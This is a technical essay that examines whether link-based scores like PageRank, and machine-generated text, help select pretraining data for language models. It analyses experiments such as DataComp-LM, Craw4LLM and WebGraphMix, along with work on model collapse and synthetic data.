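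The weaker Edge Swap suggested earlier, with a reliability factor $q(u)$ for each linking source, doesn't solve this, because dependence is a relation between links, not a property of one linking page. The first link that a model writes to a site may be good evidence, while the thousandth adds almost nothing, and a single discount for each source can't reflect this difference. A better score would group linkers that probably share their errors and let each group's contribution level off as the group grows. Such a score would also violate Node Redirect. Ten dependent links to one page count as about 1.8, but if the page is split into two copies with five links each, the links count as about 1.7 per copy, or 3.3 in total.

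Seed sets offer limited protection here. A farm can multiply the outside score $e$ by at most 3.6, but $e$ sums the contributions of all links from pages that have received trust. If many trusted sites use one model to select their links, each additional site increases $e$, while the evidence those links provide levels off. Approximate isolation also becomes doubtful, because it assumes that the owner of a good page chose where its links go.

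### Copied and bought links

One reply is that links made by people were never independent either, and the TrustRank study has examples. Spam was heavily overrepresented among the sites that led to the most others, because spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large public list of websites. Thirteen sites in the test sample served only as targets for banner adverts and owed their high PageRank entirely to automatic links. Most links to another 37 sites were also automatic, such as notices naming the company that hosted a site. People also paid for links. Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Manually Nailing Site's PageRank* (2006) reported a discussion among site owners who had noticed that the PageRank of people selling links on eBay was falling.

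The correlation $r$ between links was above zero long before language models, and PageRank was useful anyway. But how widely an error spreads also matters. Suppose 1,000 links come from 100 independent circles of ten sites, and the sites within each circle copy one another heavily, with a correlation of 0.5. Each circle then counts as 1.8 independent links, and together they count as 182. If all 1,000 authors instead use the same model, and this gives every pair of links a correlation of only 0.1, the links count as 9.9. Weak dependence across the whole web can destroy far more evidence than heavy copying within small groups, and it is harder to notice because no two pages need to look alike.

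A model might also choose links more carefully than the average site owner, in which case its links should carry some weight. But they should count as endorsements from one reliable source, even if they appear on a thousand sites.

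## Experiments that train models on data chosen by link scores

The theorems don't settle whether training on text chosen by links makes a better model, but three groups have trained models to test this. The DataComp-LM team filtered pages by PageRank in 2024. In *Craw4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) simulated crawlers that fetch pages in different orders. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) mixed text from central and remote parts of the host graph.

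### PageRank as a filter

The DataComp-LM team started from Common Crawl pages that had passed rule-based filters and deduplication. They looked up the PageRank of each page's host, dropped pages whose hosts were missing from the graph, and sorted the rest into five bins. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on about 28 billion tokens from each bin, and another on a sample from all five.

| Training data | CORE score |
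|---|---|
| All bins together | 27.8 |
| Bin 1 | 26.1 |
| Bin 2 | 27.3 |
| Bin 3 | 26.6 |
| Bin 4 | 26.3 |
| Bin 5 | 27.1 |

The published table does not show whether bin 1 has the highest or the lowest PageRank, but it almost certainly holds the best-linked hosts. The team also compared seven kinds of filter, and the top 20% of pages by PageRank scored 26.1 there, a score that only bin 1 matches. If so, the best-linked fifth of the pool produced the worst of the five models and the second-best-linked fifth produced the best, with no trend across the bins. PageRank also came last among the seven filters. In that comparison, the unfiltered pool scored 27.5 and the text classifier that the team adopted scored 30.2.

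Every bin did worse than the pool, which is odd. If each page had a fixed value regardless of the rest of the corpus, the pool would score about 26.7, the average of the bins. Variety could explain the difference, since each bin contains only hosts of similar prominence, while the pool contains all kinds. That would fit the earlier argument that a fixed score per source can't express what the source adds to a corpus.

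The experiment is a narrow test of link authority. Common Crawl had already used link scores to decide what to fetch, so pages on poorly linked hosts were scarce from the start, and the rule-based filters had removed some of the junk that PageRank might have caught. The experiment therefore measured what a second link filter adds after the first. The team also used Common Crawl's published PageRank scores, not a version that spreads trust from a seed set. Ostendorff suggests that the result may also be poor because comparing hosts across all top-level domains, such as .com and .de, hides a positive relation between PageRank and quality inside each one.

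### How large a gap chance can produce

Two models trained on the same data get different scores, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three full runs of the baseline that differed only in these respects averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of test tasks, a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about

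$$\sqrt{2} \times 0.25 \approx 0.35$$

so a gap of up to 0.7 points could easily be luck. CORE scores probably vary more, because the correction for guessing stretches differences: on a test with two options per question, it doubles them. A gap of about one point between two CORE scores is therefore weak evidence.

By this standard, the 1.2-point difference between the best and worst PageRank bins could well be chance. On average, the bins score 1.1 points below the pool. That gap is harder to dismiss because the bins' average covers five runs, but the pool's score comes from only one. If we instead use the pool's score of 27.5 from the other comparison, the gap shrinks to 0.8 points.

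Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, which differs between models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the differences were still substantial when the data order was fixed. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a standard deviation of only 0.1, but this is probably an underestimate because its three runs shared the first 90% of their training.

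None of the link experiments has the repeated runs needed to measure variation between runs directly. The DataComp-LM team acknowledged that they had not sufficiently explored this variation. Yu and colleagues trained each model once, as did Badoni and colleagues, who state in their preprint's checklist that they report no error bars.

### Ordering a crawl by incoming links

The *Craw4LLM* experiments concern an earlier decision, which pages to fetch. Yu and colleagues simulated crawls using the 900 million English pages in ClueWeb22, a stored snapshot of the web from a commercial search engine, and the links between them. Each crawler started from 10,000 random pages, queued the pages they linked to, fetched the 10,000 queued pages with the highest priority, and repeated this until it had 20 million.

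The three crawlers differed in how they prioritized pages. One used the number of incoming links, which correlates closely with PageRank and served as a stand-in for it. Another set priorities at random. The third, which gives the paper its name, used the DataComp-LM text classifier. The team trained a model with 411 million parameters on each crawl's 20 million pages. In further runs, the first two crawlers fetched twice as many pages, and the team kept the half that the classifier scored highest.

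As a reference point, Yu and colleagues trained a model on a random sample from the 10% of ClueWeb22 pages that the classifier rated highest. They call this the oracle.

| Priority | Pages crawled (millions) | CORE score | Share of oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle (no crawl) | – | 22.4 | 100% |
| Text classifier | 20 | 21.3 | 95.3% |
| Random | 20 | 17.5 | 78.1% |
| Incoming links | 20 | 15.6 | 69.5% |
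| Random, then best half | 40 | 19.6 | 87.7% |
| Incoming links, then best half | 40 | 18.7 | 83.3% |

The oracle is the best that this classifier can do with the whole pool, not the best possible corpus. The model trained on the random crawl scored 51.9% on one test of factual completions, compared with 49.5% for the model trained on the oracle's data.

When each crawl collected 20 million pages, the model trained on pages crawled by incoming links scored 1.9 points lower than the one trained on pages crawled at random. By the rough estimate above, chance would not usually produce a gap this large, so this is the strongest evidence in these experiments that favouring well-linked pages can do harm. Performance fell most on trivia. The model from the link-ordered crawl answered 1.4% of questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* correctly, compared with 4.6% for the model from the random crawl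 and 13.2% for the model from the classifier's crawl.

Filtering by text closes most of the gap between link-ordered and random crawls if the crawler fetches enough pages. With 20 million pages and no filter, the average task score, uncorrected for guessing, is 34.6% for the random crawl and 33.2% for the link-ordered one. Yu and colleagues also crawled 80 million pages and kept the best quarter. The averages were then 37.0% and 36.7%, so heavily linked pages evidently include plenty of good text along with the bad.

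Yu and colleagues estimate that the link-ordered crawler would have to collect 96 million pages to match what the classifier achieves with 20 million, so the classifier needs only 21% as many. But the crawler has to fetch a page before the classifier can score it. If we count every page fetched and scored, the figure rises to 48%, or about 46 million pages. That is still a large saving, but it reduces the load on websites less than the 21% figure suggests.

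### How counting links fails while links stay informative

In the same paper, Yu and colleagues found that the classifier's score for a page was correlated with the average score of the pages it links to. The scores of pages two links apart were also correlated. A link from a good page is therefore some evidence that its target is good, even though a higher number of links to a page is, if anything, slight evidence that its text is worse.

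These findings are compatible. Suppose page X has three incoming links from pages that the classifier rates at 0.9, and page Y has 100 incoming links from pages it rates at 0.01. If good pages tend to link to good pages, X is the better bet. Yet a link count puts Y far ahead, and PageRank with equal baseline weights does the same. If each linking page has no other links in or out, a decay factor of 0.85 gives

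$$PR(X) = 1 + 3 \times 0.85 = 3.55, \qquad PR(Y) = 1 + 100 \times 0.85 = 86$$

Now let the baseline weight of each linking page be its classifier rating, and give X and Y no weight of their own:

$$PR(X) = 3 \times 0.85 \times 0.9 \approx 2.30, \qquad PR(Y) = 100 \times 0.85 \times 0.01 = 0.85$$

X now ranks above Y, and the method is still PageRank because only the baseline weights have changed. The protection is partial, since Y would overtake X again with 300 such links. Averaging over linking pages, which gives X 0.9 and Y 0.01, would fix this, but a site could then raise its score by getting rid of its weaker linkers.

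It isn't clear how much of the correlation comes from trust between sites, because many links lead to other pages on the same host, and pages on one host tend to resemble one another. A crawler could still benefit from these links, but a host-level score could not, because it leaves them out. *Craw4LLM* also doesn't test whether spreading quality scores along links is a good way to choose text. Its crawler uses links only to discover pages, then scores each page on its own text.

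### Betweenness and the mixing of central and remote hosts

Badoni, Chen and Wang chose text by links after crawling. They call their method WebGraphMix. It uses two measures of a host's importance, one of which has not come up so far. The betweenness centrality of a node is the number of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it:

$$c(v) = \sum_{x,\,y} \frac{n_v(x,y)}{n(x,y)}$$

The sum covers every pair of other nodes with a route from $x$ to $y$. The denominator is the number of shortest routes from $x$ to $y$, and the numerator is the number of those that pass through $v$. If a pair has two shortest routes and $v$ is on one of them, that pair adds half a point to $v$'s score.

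In the three-page example, where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A, the only shortest paths that pass through another page are from C to B through A and from B to A through C. A and C therefore each score 1, and B scores 0. If we add page D, which links to B and has no incoming links, B lies on the shortest paths from D to A and C. B's score rises to 2, level with C and ahead of A, because betweenness rewards a page for connecting other pages, whether or not anyone trusts it.

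Their list of the ten hosts with the highest betweenness supports this. Facebook, Google and YouTube lead, but toptohigh.com, whose sample text is an article about business marketing, ranks above LinkedIn and the English Wikipedia. The other measure is Katz centrality, which resembles PageRank but passes a node's full score along every link instead of dividing it among the links.

Badoni and colleagues computed both measures on a graph of 13.9 million hosts and 439.6 million links. They call it the full host graph, but Common Crawl lists 269.0 million hosts in its graph for early 2026, so theirs was probably a reduced version. The text came from a corpus of about 200 billion tokens that had passed the same kind of cleaning as the DataComp-LM pool. They gave each document its host's score. For each selection, they trained a 412-million-parameter model on 8.2 billion tokens, a 1.4-billion-parameter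 model on 28 billion tokens, or both.

They tested the models on 23 tasks, counting one sentence-completion test twice in slightly different forms. Their averages are plain accuracy without a correction for guessing, so they can't be compared with CORE scores. These are the results for the larger model:

| Selection | Commonsense | Reading | Knowledge | Symbolic reasoning | Language | All tasks |
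|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.3 | 37.9 | 34.2 | 19.6 | 39.9 | 39.8 |
| Highest eigenvector centrality ("PageRank") | 56.9 | 37.4 | 34.8 | 19.3 | 38.1 | 39.6 |
| Highest betweenness | 56.7 | 37.1 | 33.9 | 19.9 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| Lowest betweenness | 57.4 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 19.8 | 39.5 | 40.0 |
| Highest Katz centrality | 56.1 | 35.5 | 34.4 | 20.4 | 39.1 | 39.2 |
| Lowest Katz centrality | 57.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 | 20.2 | 40.2 | 40.5 |
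| Half highest, half lowest betweenness | 59.5 | 39.4 | 35.4 | 21.4 | 40.2 | 41.4 |
| Text classifier | 59.8 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 20.7 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| Classifier combined with half-and-half mix | 60.8 | 42.6 | 39.7 | 22.6 | 41.9 | 43.8 |

Badoni and colleagues report an average symbolic reasoning score of 19.0 for random selection, but the four task scores they list average 19.6, which is the figure used here.

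For the row labeled "PageRank", they ranked hosts by eigenvector centrality, a different measure, and cited earlier work that treats the two as interchangeable. But eigenvector centrality has no baseline weight, and it fails Edge Multiplication, the axiom that stops a source from gaining influence by multiplying its links. On a host graph, a directory that links to a million hosts therefore gives each of them its full score, whereas PageRank would give each a millionth of what the directory passes on. The result, 0.2 points below random selection, is therefore weak evidence about PageRank. Ostendorff nevertheless cites it as a finding about PageRank-based selection that agrees with his own crawl simulations. The DataComp-LM experiment is still the only direct evidence on PageRank as a filter.

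### Whether remote hosts teach facts

According to Badoni and colleagues, central hosts are better for reasoning, and remote hosts are better for factual knowledge and common sense. They suggest that central sites expose a model to patterns that recur across many subjects, while small sites have specialised information found nowhere else.

At the larger size, the knowledge scores lean that way. Text from the lowest-ranked hosts beat random text by 1.2 points with betweenness and 1.1 with Katz centrality. The knowledge category includes logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, which hardly measure factual knowledge. Without them, the gains are 0.8 and 1.4 points. The results on the *Jeopardy!* questions differ slightly. Models trained on random text answered 15.3% correctly, those trained on the lowest-ranked hosts 14.5% and 16.5%, and those trained on the highest-ranked hosts only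 10.1% and 12.0%. This suggests that prominent hosts are poor sources of trivia, rather than that remote ones are especially good. Consistent with this, the link-ordered crawl in *Craw4LLM* also did badly on these questions.

The smaller models didn't show the benefit, however. Their knowledge score was 26.8 when trained on random text, 26.4 on text from the hosts with the lowest betweenness, and 26.2 on text from the hosts with the lowest Katz scores.

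The claim about reasoning is weaker. Badoni and colleagues report a gain of 1.4 points for the hosts with the highest Katz centrality, but the gain is only 0.8 points against the corrected random score of 19.6. One of the four reasoning tasks asks the model to repeat words in a given pattern, and its scores move in steps of 3.1 points, which implies about 32 questions. One more correct answer on that task raises the category average by 0.8 points, as much as the corrected gain. The gain for the hosts with the lowest Katz centrality was almost as large, at 0.6 points, so these results don't show a special advantage for central hosts.

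### Whether a mixture helps

The half-and-half mixture beat random selection by 1.6 points, more than three times the half-point spread among the three baseline runs described earlier. But it was the best of six mixtures, so part of its lead is probably luck. There may well be a real benefit, since the six mixtures average 40.7, which is 0.9 points above random selection, and five of the six beat random selection.

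The source of the gain is less clear. More than half of it comes from three tasks: a multiple-choice test of common sense, a task about closing brackets, and the logic puzzles. On *Jeopardy!*, the mixture scored 13.0%, which is worse than the 15.3% for random text. On the common-sense test, the mixture scored 31.8%, while its two ingredients scored 24.2% and 24.3% separately. That could mean that central and remote text complement each other, as Badoni and colleagues argue. But the test has five options per question, so the ingredients scored not far above the 20% expected from guessing, and small models' scores on such tasks often vary considerably.

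They also argue that the method works better as models grow, because the best mixture gained 0.1 points at the smaller size and 1.6 at the larger. But a different mixture was best at each size, and the one that won with the larger model scored 31.5 with the smaller one, a full point below random text. The DataComp-LM team found that datasets which did well at the smaller size mostly did well with seven-billion-parameter models too, so this reversal is a reason for caution. Size could be the real cause, as larger models have more room for specialised knowledge, but two sizes with one run each can't establish that.

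### What the combined score contains

The last row of the table matters most for a developer. Production pipelines already have text classifiers, so links are worth using only if they add something to the classifier. Badoni and colleagues find that all 18 of their combinations of links and classifier beat the classifier alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, and conclude that links add largely independent information.

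To combine the scores, they first put each on a common scale with the formula

$$\hat{s}_i = \exp\bigl(s_i - \max_j s_j\bigr)$$

The highest score becomes 1, and how far the others fall below it depends on the original scores. Betweenness scores are very uneven. Facebook has the highest, 0.198, while most hosts score between $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-5}$.

| Host | Betweenness | After the formula |
|---|---|---|
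| facebook.com | 0.198 | 1.000 |
| google.com | 0.118 | 0.923 |
| en.wikipedia.org | 0.0246 | 0.841 |
| Upper end of the main group | 0.00001 | 0.820 |
| Lowest hosts | almost 0 | 0.820 |

Nearly every host therefore gets a score of 0.820. A host with ten billion times the betweenness of another has the same score to four decimal places. The classifier's scores are probabilities, so the same formula spreads them from about 0.37 to 1.

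For the multiplied version, we can see exactly what ranking results. Write $c$ for a document's betweenness and $q$ for its classifier score. Then

$$\exp(c - c_{\max}) \times \exp(q - q_{\max}) = \exp(c + q - \text{constant})$$

Ranking by the product is the same as ranking by $c + q$. For most hosts, $c$ changes the classifier's score by less than 0.00001. The documents are therefore effectively ranked by classifier score, except that Facebook pages get a bonus of 0.198, Wikipedia pages get 0.025, and pages on a few other very large hosts get similar bonuses.

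To find good text on remote hosts, the team divided centrality by quality and took the documents with the lowest result. By the same algebra, these are the documents with the highest $q - c$, so they are again the ones the classifier scores highest, this time with a penalty for highly central hosts. If the code follows the printed formula, the "central and good" and "remote and good" halves of the winning mixture contain largely the same documents, and many of them appear twice unless something removes the overlap.

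The bonus can matter for the giant hosts. Ostendorff found that the median English-language host scores only 0.0005 on this classifier, so an extra 0.025 might admit a large share of Wikipedia, and the corresponding penalty might exclude it. Link information therefore has some effect on selection, but only for a handful of famous sites that a developer could list by hand.

Most hosts have Katz centrality scores close to 0.000275, and a few have higher ones. The formula makes nearly all these scores equal to within about 0.0001, so adding them to the classifier's scores, or multiplying the two, leaves the classifier's ranking almost unchanged.

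The results fit this reading. According to the captions, every combination in the experiments with smaller models was a sum or a product, including in the runs that took the lowest-ranked documents. If the classifier dominates the ranking, those runs selected the worst text. They scored 30.0 to 30.5, below the 32.5 of random text. With the larger models, the runs for remote hosts used subtraction and division, which should select the best text, and they scored 43.1 to 43.6. Badoni and colleagues attribute this reversal to model size, but the change of formula explains it without any effect of size.

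### Why every combination beat the classifier alone

All 18 combined rankings did better than the classifier alone, which is hard to explain if they are nearly the same as the classifier's ranking. But all 18 were compared with the same single baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, every comparison would look favourable, and 18 wins would be no more convincing than a few.

The task scores suggest that this happened. The winning combination beat the classifier by 35.5 points in total across the 23 tasks, and 22.2 of those points came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, and the five-option common-sense test. The classifier-only model scored 50.8% and 21.9% on these, about what guessing would give. Scores on both tasks were also very unstable across nine Katz combinations that should have had almost the same training text, ranging from 46.4% to 62.5% on BoolQ and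 from 20.2% to 38.2% on the common-sense test.

Leaving out these two tasks changes the comparison:

| Selection, larger model | All 23 tasks | Without the two unstable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier alone | 42.3 | 42.9 |
| Nine Katz combinations, range | 43.0–43.2 | 42.5–43.4 |
| Nine Katz combinations, average | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| Best betweenness combination | 43.8 | 43.5 |

Without these two tasks, the classifier falls within the range of the Katz combinations. This result deserves limited weight, because dropping the tasks with the largest gaps after seeing the results is bound to shrink the difference. A small advantage also remains, averaging 0.3 points over all 18 combinations. But the two tasks' wide swings between near-identical selections are a good reason to distrust them in particular.

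In slides from a May 2026 talk, Badoni and colleagues list ten Katz combinations with overall averages between 43.0 and 43.2. This range is surprisingly narrow, given how much the models' scores on single tasks differ. If it reflects the true noise, the classifier-only score of 42.3 is too low to be due to chance, and the baseline must have differed from the other runs in some further way. Scores for the smaller models vary more. Adding Katz centrality gave 35.1 and multiplying by it gave 34.3, although the two methods should select almost the same data. The classifier alone gave 34.5.

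The best combination's lead over the others could be due to chance. The 18 averages have a mean of 43.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.25. If all 18 selections were equally good, we would expect the highest average to be about 43.7, and it was 43.8. WebOrganizer, which sorts documents by topic and format and doesn't use links, came close, scoring 43.4 with the same classifier. But tuning its mixture took 512 small training runs, while the team reports that the link scores took under nine hours of computing.

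So the experiments don't show whether links add information that a text classifier lacks. They were a weak test of links because the formula gave almost all hosts the same value.

### Experiments that would settle more

No one seems to have published an independent repetition of the WebGraphMix experiments. When Ostendorff reviewed earlier work in October 2026, he discussed only these three training experiments on selecting text by link position. His own study simulates crawls and counts the good pages they collect, without training models.

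A fairer version of the combined test would be easy to design. It could replace each host's centrality with its percentile, so that a host above 60% of the others gets 0.6. The difference between ordinary hosts would then count as much as the difference between Facebook and Wikipedia. A better test would take only documents that the classifier rates about equally, split them by link score, and train a model on each half with several random seeds. Any consistent difference between the resulting models would have to come from something that link scores capture and the classifier misses.

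All the link-based selections in these experiments used general prominence: PageRank from the published graph, incoming links, eigenvector centrality, Katz centrality or betweenness. None used the kind of score that the theorems favour, which gives the baseline weight to trusted sources or to hosts whose text a classifier has rated highly. The correlation that *Craw4LLM* found between linked pages suggests that such a score can draw on more information than a count of links, and the results on link farms show that it would also be much harder to inflate.

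## Experiments on training with machine-generated text

A source-quality score that admits machine-generated text has failed only if that text makes the trained model worse. The evidence on this seems mixed. In studies of model collapse, models lose knowledge when trained on the output of other models, but developers also generate trillions of tokens of training text because it improves their results.

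### How model collapse works

Model collapse is the loss of knowledge and variety over several rounds in which each model learns from text that the previous one wrote. Take 1,000 documents written by people, each about a different fact. A model learns from them and writes 1,000 new documents, picking the fact for each at random from its training set. It will write about some facts two or three times and skip others. The chance that it skips a given fact is

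$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

so about 630 facts survive. A second model then learns only from the first model's documents and writes 1,000 more. It can't bring back the lost facts, because it never saw them, and it loses others in the same way. About 470 facts remain after the second round and 160 after the tenth. Real models also add errors of their own, and people often run them at settings that favour likely wordings, which would remove rare cases faster.

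The best-known experiments on training with machine-generated text are in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events in the original data vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed. The effect appeared in language models and in two simpler kinds of generative model.

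### Replacing human text or adding to it

In the example, each round's documents replace those of the round before. Suppose that developers instead keep every document and train each model on the whole collection. After ten rounds, the collection has 11,000 documents and still contains all 1,000 facts, because it includes the originals. But about 50 facts that no model repeated are diluted. Each now appears in one document out of 11,000 instead of one out of 1,000, and a model may not learn a fact it sees so rarely.

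*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reviews proofs that training only on the previous model's output leads to severe collapse, while mixing in clean data reduces it for a broad class of learning methods. Gerstgrasser and colleagues contributed one of these proofs in 2024, for linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of their inputs.

Training on the web is closer to adding machine-generated text to human text than to replacing human text with it. Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, and a corpus such as CuraWeb includes pages from 2013. But old pages don't cover recent events, so for knowledge of those events the protection depends on how much people still write.

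*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that sufficient human data can stop collapse, that small, fixed shares do not, and that the required amount is an open question. A small share fails most easily on rare cases. If each round uses 100,000 documents and people wrote 1% of them, a fact found in one of every 10,000 human documents will appear in the human text in only about one round in ten.

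*Context Collapse* also describes a more alarming theorem, by Dohmatob and colleagues, on "strong model collapse". Under its conditions, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. A much simpler problem shows how this could happen. Suppose we estimate an average from $n$ measurements with variance $\sigma^2$, and a fraction $p$ of them comes from a source that is off by $\delta$. The expected squared error is

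$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + p^2\delta^2$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. If $\delta = \sigma$ and $p$ is 0.1%, the error can't fall below a millionth of $\sigma^2$, and this minimum starts to matter at around a million measurements. If $p$ is 10%, it matters from about 100. So a tiny share of faulty data can halt progress, but only once the remaining error is already very small. The theorem covers richer models than this one, and in some conditions the harm is greater for larger models. But it describes the limit as data grows, so a developer can't use it to tell how much worse a given model will be.

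### Text that developers generate on purpose

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus that Nvidia made from Common Crawl snapshots of 2013 to 2024. The corpus has 4.4 trillion tokens of original text and 1.9 trillion tokens that a 12-billion-parameter model produced by rewriting web pages. To remove noise and errors, the model rewrote pages rated low in quality in the style of Wikipedia. From highly rated pages, it produced question-and-answer pairs, shorter versions, and extracts or lists of the main facts. The team then deleted incomplete and very short outputs, along with stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version".

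"Nemotron-CC: Transforming Common Crawl into a Refined Long-Horizon Pretraining Dataset" compares eight-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, 73% of them from the corpus being tested. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, the model trained on the high-quality subset of Nemotron-CC, almost half of which is synthetic, scored 59.0, while the model trained on the DataComp-LM corpus scored 53.4. Their averages over ten tests were 60.1 and 57.0, respectively. But the two corpora also differ in their quality classifiers and in how the text was extracted, so the synthetic text may account for only part of the improvement.

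Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, made more controlled comparisons. They trained a separate 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens from each collection and averaged its results on 12 tests. These averages are on a different scale from CORE scores. Some of the text came from FineWeb, a large filtered web corpus. Its companion classifier, FineWeb-Edu, rates a page's educational value from 0 to 5.

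| Training text | Origin | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM corpus | Web | 13.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, synthetic part | Model rewrites of web pages | 13.5 |
| REWIRE | Model rewrites of web pages | 13.5 |
| FineWeb pages rated 4 or 5 | Web | 11.8 |
| Cosmopedia | Textbooks, stories and articles that a model composed | 10.3 |
| SYNTH | Synthetic | 10.0 |
| FineWeb pages rated 0 or 1 | Web | 8.8 |

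Synthetic collections come close to the best web text, and even the weakest of them beats poor web pages. A score that ranked all web text above all machine-generated text would put much of this table in the wrong order.

### The proportions that worked

Niklaus and colleagues then had small models rewrite highly rated FineWeb pages as maths problems, lists of questions and answers, tables or tutorials. They mixed the rewrites with original pages in different proportions, always with 21 billion tokens in total. These are the averages over the four formats, with the score for FineWeb alone added from the earlier comparison:

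| Synthetic share | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11.8 |
| 10% | 15.1 |
| 30% | 15.8 |
| 50% | 16.4 |
| 60% | 16.8 |
| 80% | 16.8 |
| 90% | 16.7 |

The gain is too large to be due to chance. In 72 further runs with varied starting parameters and data order, adding tables to the same web text raised the average score by 4.7 to 5.2 points at four model sizes. Scores for the same data and model size had a standard deviation of at most 0.5.

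What the models gained is less certain. Two thirds of the improvement came with the first 10% of synthetic text, which suggests they quickly learned something simple, such as how to answer questions. In one set of runs with half synthetic text, a third to a half of the gain over FineWeb alone came from a single test, SQuAD, which measures how well a model answers questions about a passage. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), an early study of the method, likewise attributes its gains partly to styles that resemble the tests, and partly to cleaner text. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation, because the rewrites shared ten-word sequences with the tests slightly less often than the original pages did. However, this check would miss paraphrased questions.

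Training on rewrites alone worked less well. With one small model as the generator, removing the web text lowered scores by 0.1 points for the maths-problem format and by 1.1 to 2.0 points for the other formats. On HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, models trained only on rewrites scored 6.1 to 7.0, compared with 7.5 for the original pages. Adding back half the original text raised the scores to between 7.4 and 7.7. Some human text seems necessary, but the experiment that varied the proportions suggests that 10% may be enough for these tests.

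These results show that a large share of machine-generated text doesn't necessarily harm a model. They don't refute the work on model collapse, because the experiments ran for only one round. One model rewrote pages and another learned from the rewrites, but nobody repeated the process with the second model's output.

### Why the open web is a different case

A developer who generates training text knows where it came from, so they can choose how much of it to use. With text from the open web, the developer has to guess which pages a model wrote, and doesn't know what prompt was used or whether the model was working from a human-written text.

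Rewriting evidently makes good source text easier to learn from but does much less for bad text. When Niklaus and colleagues rewrote highly rated pages as tutorials and mixed them with similarly rated pages, the score rose from 11.8 to 14.3. When they did the same with poorly rated pages, it rose only from 8.8 to 9.6. A web page that a model wrote from a one-line prompt, with no source text, may be even less like the cases in which synthetic text helped.

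The choice of prompt also matters, and few site owners choose one for its effect on a future model. Half-and-half mixtures scored 15.3 with maths problems but only 11.8 with one of the prompts that Nvidia had used to extract knowledge, which was no better than the original pages alone.

Niklaus and colleagues also argue that variety in the output matters more than consistency. They compared generators from six model families, each with one to two billion parameters. The table gives the number of different openings (first ten characters) among 10,000 maths problems from each generator, and the share of equations that were correct. The last column is calculated from their published task results, averaged over the four formats.

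| Generator | Different openings | Correct equations | Average score of the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1,897 | 57% | 16.5 |
| Falcon 3 | 476 | 71% | 15.4 |
| Granite 3 | 1,627 | 62% | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1,041 | 72% | 14.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 1,857 | 68% | 14.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 40 | 79% | 14.4 |

The table is weak evidence for the argument. Consistent with it, SmolLM2 had the most varied openings and gave the best results, while Qwen 3 began 76% of its outputs with the same ten characters and came last. But Falcon 3 came second with few different openings, and Gemma 3 came fifth with almost as many as SmolLM2. The argument may still be right, because the first ten characters are a crude measure of variety.

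These experiments also don't show that accuracy is unimportant. The generator with the most arithmetic errors gave the best results, but the test scores hardly depended on correct arithmetic. On the one maths test, the six generators' averages were all between 11.2 and 11.7. A model that learns false medical claims from its training data can be harmful and still score just as well on these tests.

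### Whether quality classifiers favour machine-generated text

A bias in the quality classifier would affect how much machine-generated text enters a corpus. The best classifier in the DataComp-LM experiments is still in use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists it among its quality signals. The classifier's examples of wanted text included instructions and answers from OpenHermes 2.5. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes OpenHermes 2.5 as a synthetic dataset, and *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes the instruction data as generated by language models. Most of the answers therefore probably came from models, although the exact share is uncertain.

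People wrote most of the random web pages that the classifier learned to reject, so it could learn to treat a model's habits of phrasing as signs of quality. Suppose models wrote half of the wanted examples, and some stock phrase occurs in 5% of machine-written texts and 0.5% of human texts, regardless of quality. The phrase then occurs in 2.75% of the wanted examples and about 0.5% of the random pages. Because it is 5.5 times as common in the wanted examples, the classifier will score a page higher for containing it.

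*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports a similar effect in Contriever, a search model that matches questions to passages. The model favoured human-written text by 96.4 on a relative scale after fine-tuning on human-written passages, but favoured machine-written text by 49.7 after fine-tuning on machine-written versions of those passages.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier could also acquire a bias from the Llama model that rated its training pages. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) tested Llama models as judges of summaries and found that they strongly preferred summaries by models to those by people. Fine-tuning reduced this preference, most of all when the data came from people.

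The most direct test compared pages before and after a rewrite. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, took 100,000 FineWeb pages and had a 72-billion-parameter model rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. Three classifiers then scored both versions on the scale from 0 to 5:

| Classifier | Original pages | Rewritten pages |
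|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nvidia's, with labels from Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nvidia's, with labels from Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 |

With a pass mark of 3, roughly 5% to 7% of pages, depending on the classifier, were rejected before the rewrite but accepted after it. The rewritten pages had higher average FineWeb-Edu scores in all 26 subject areas the researchers checked.

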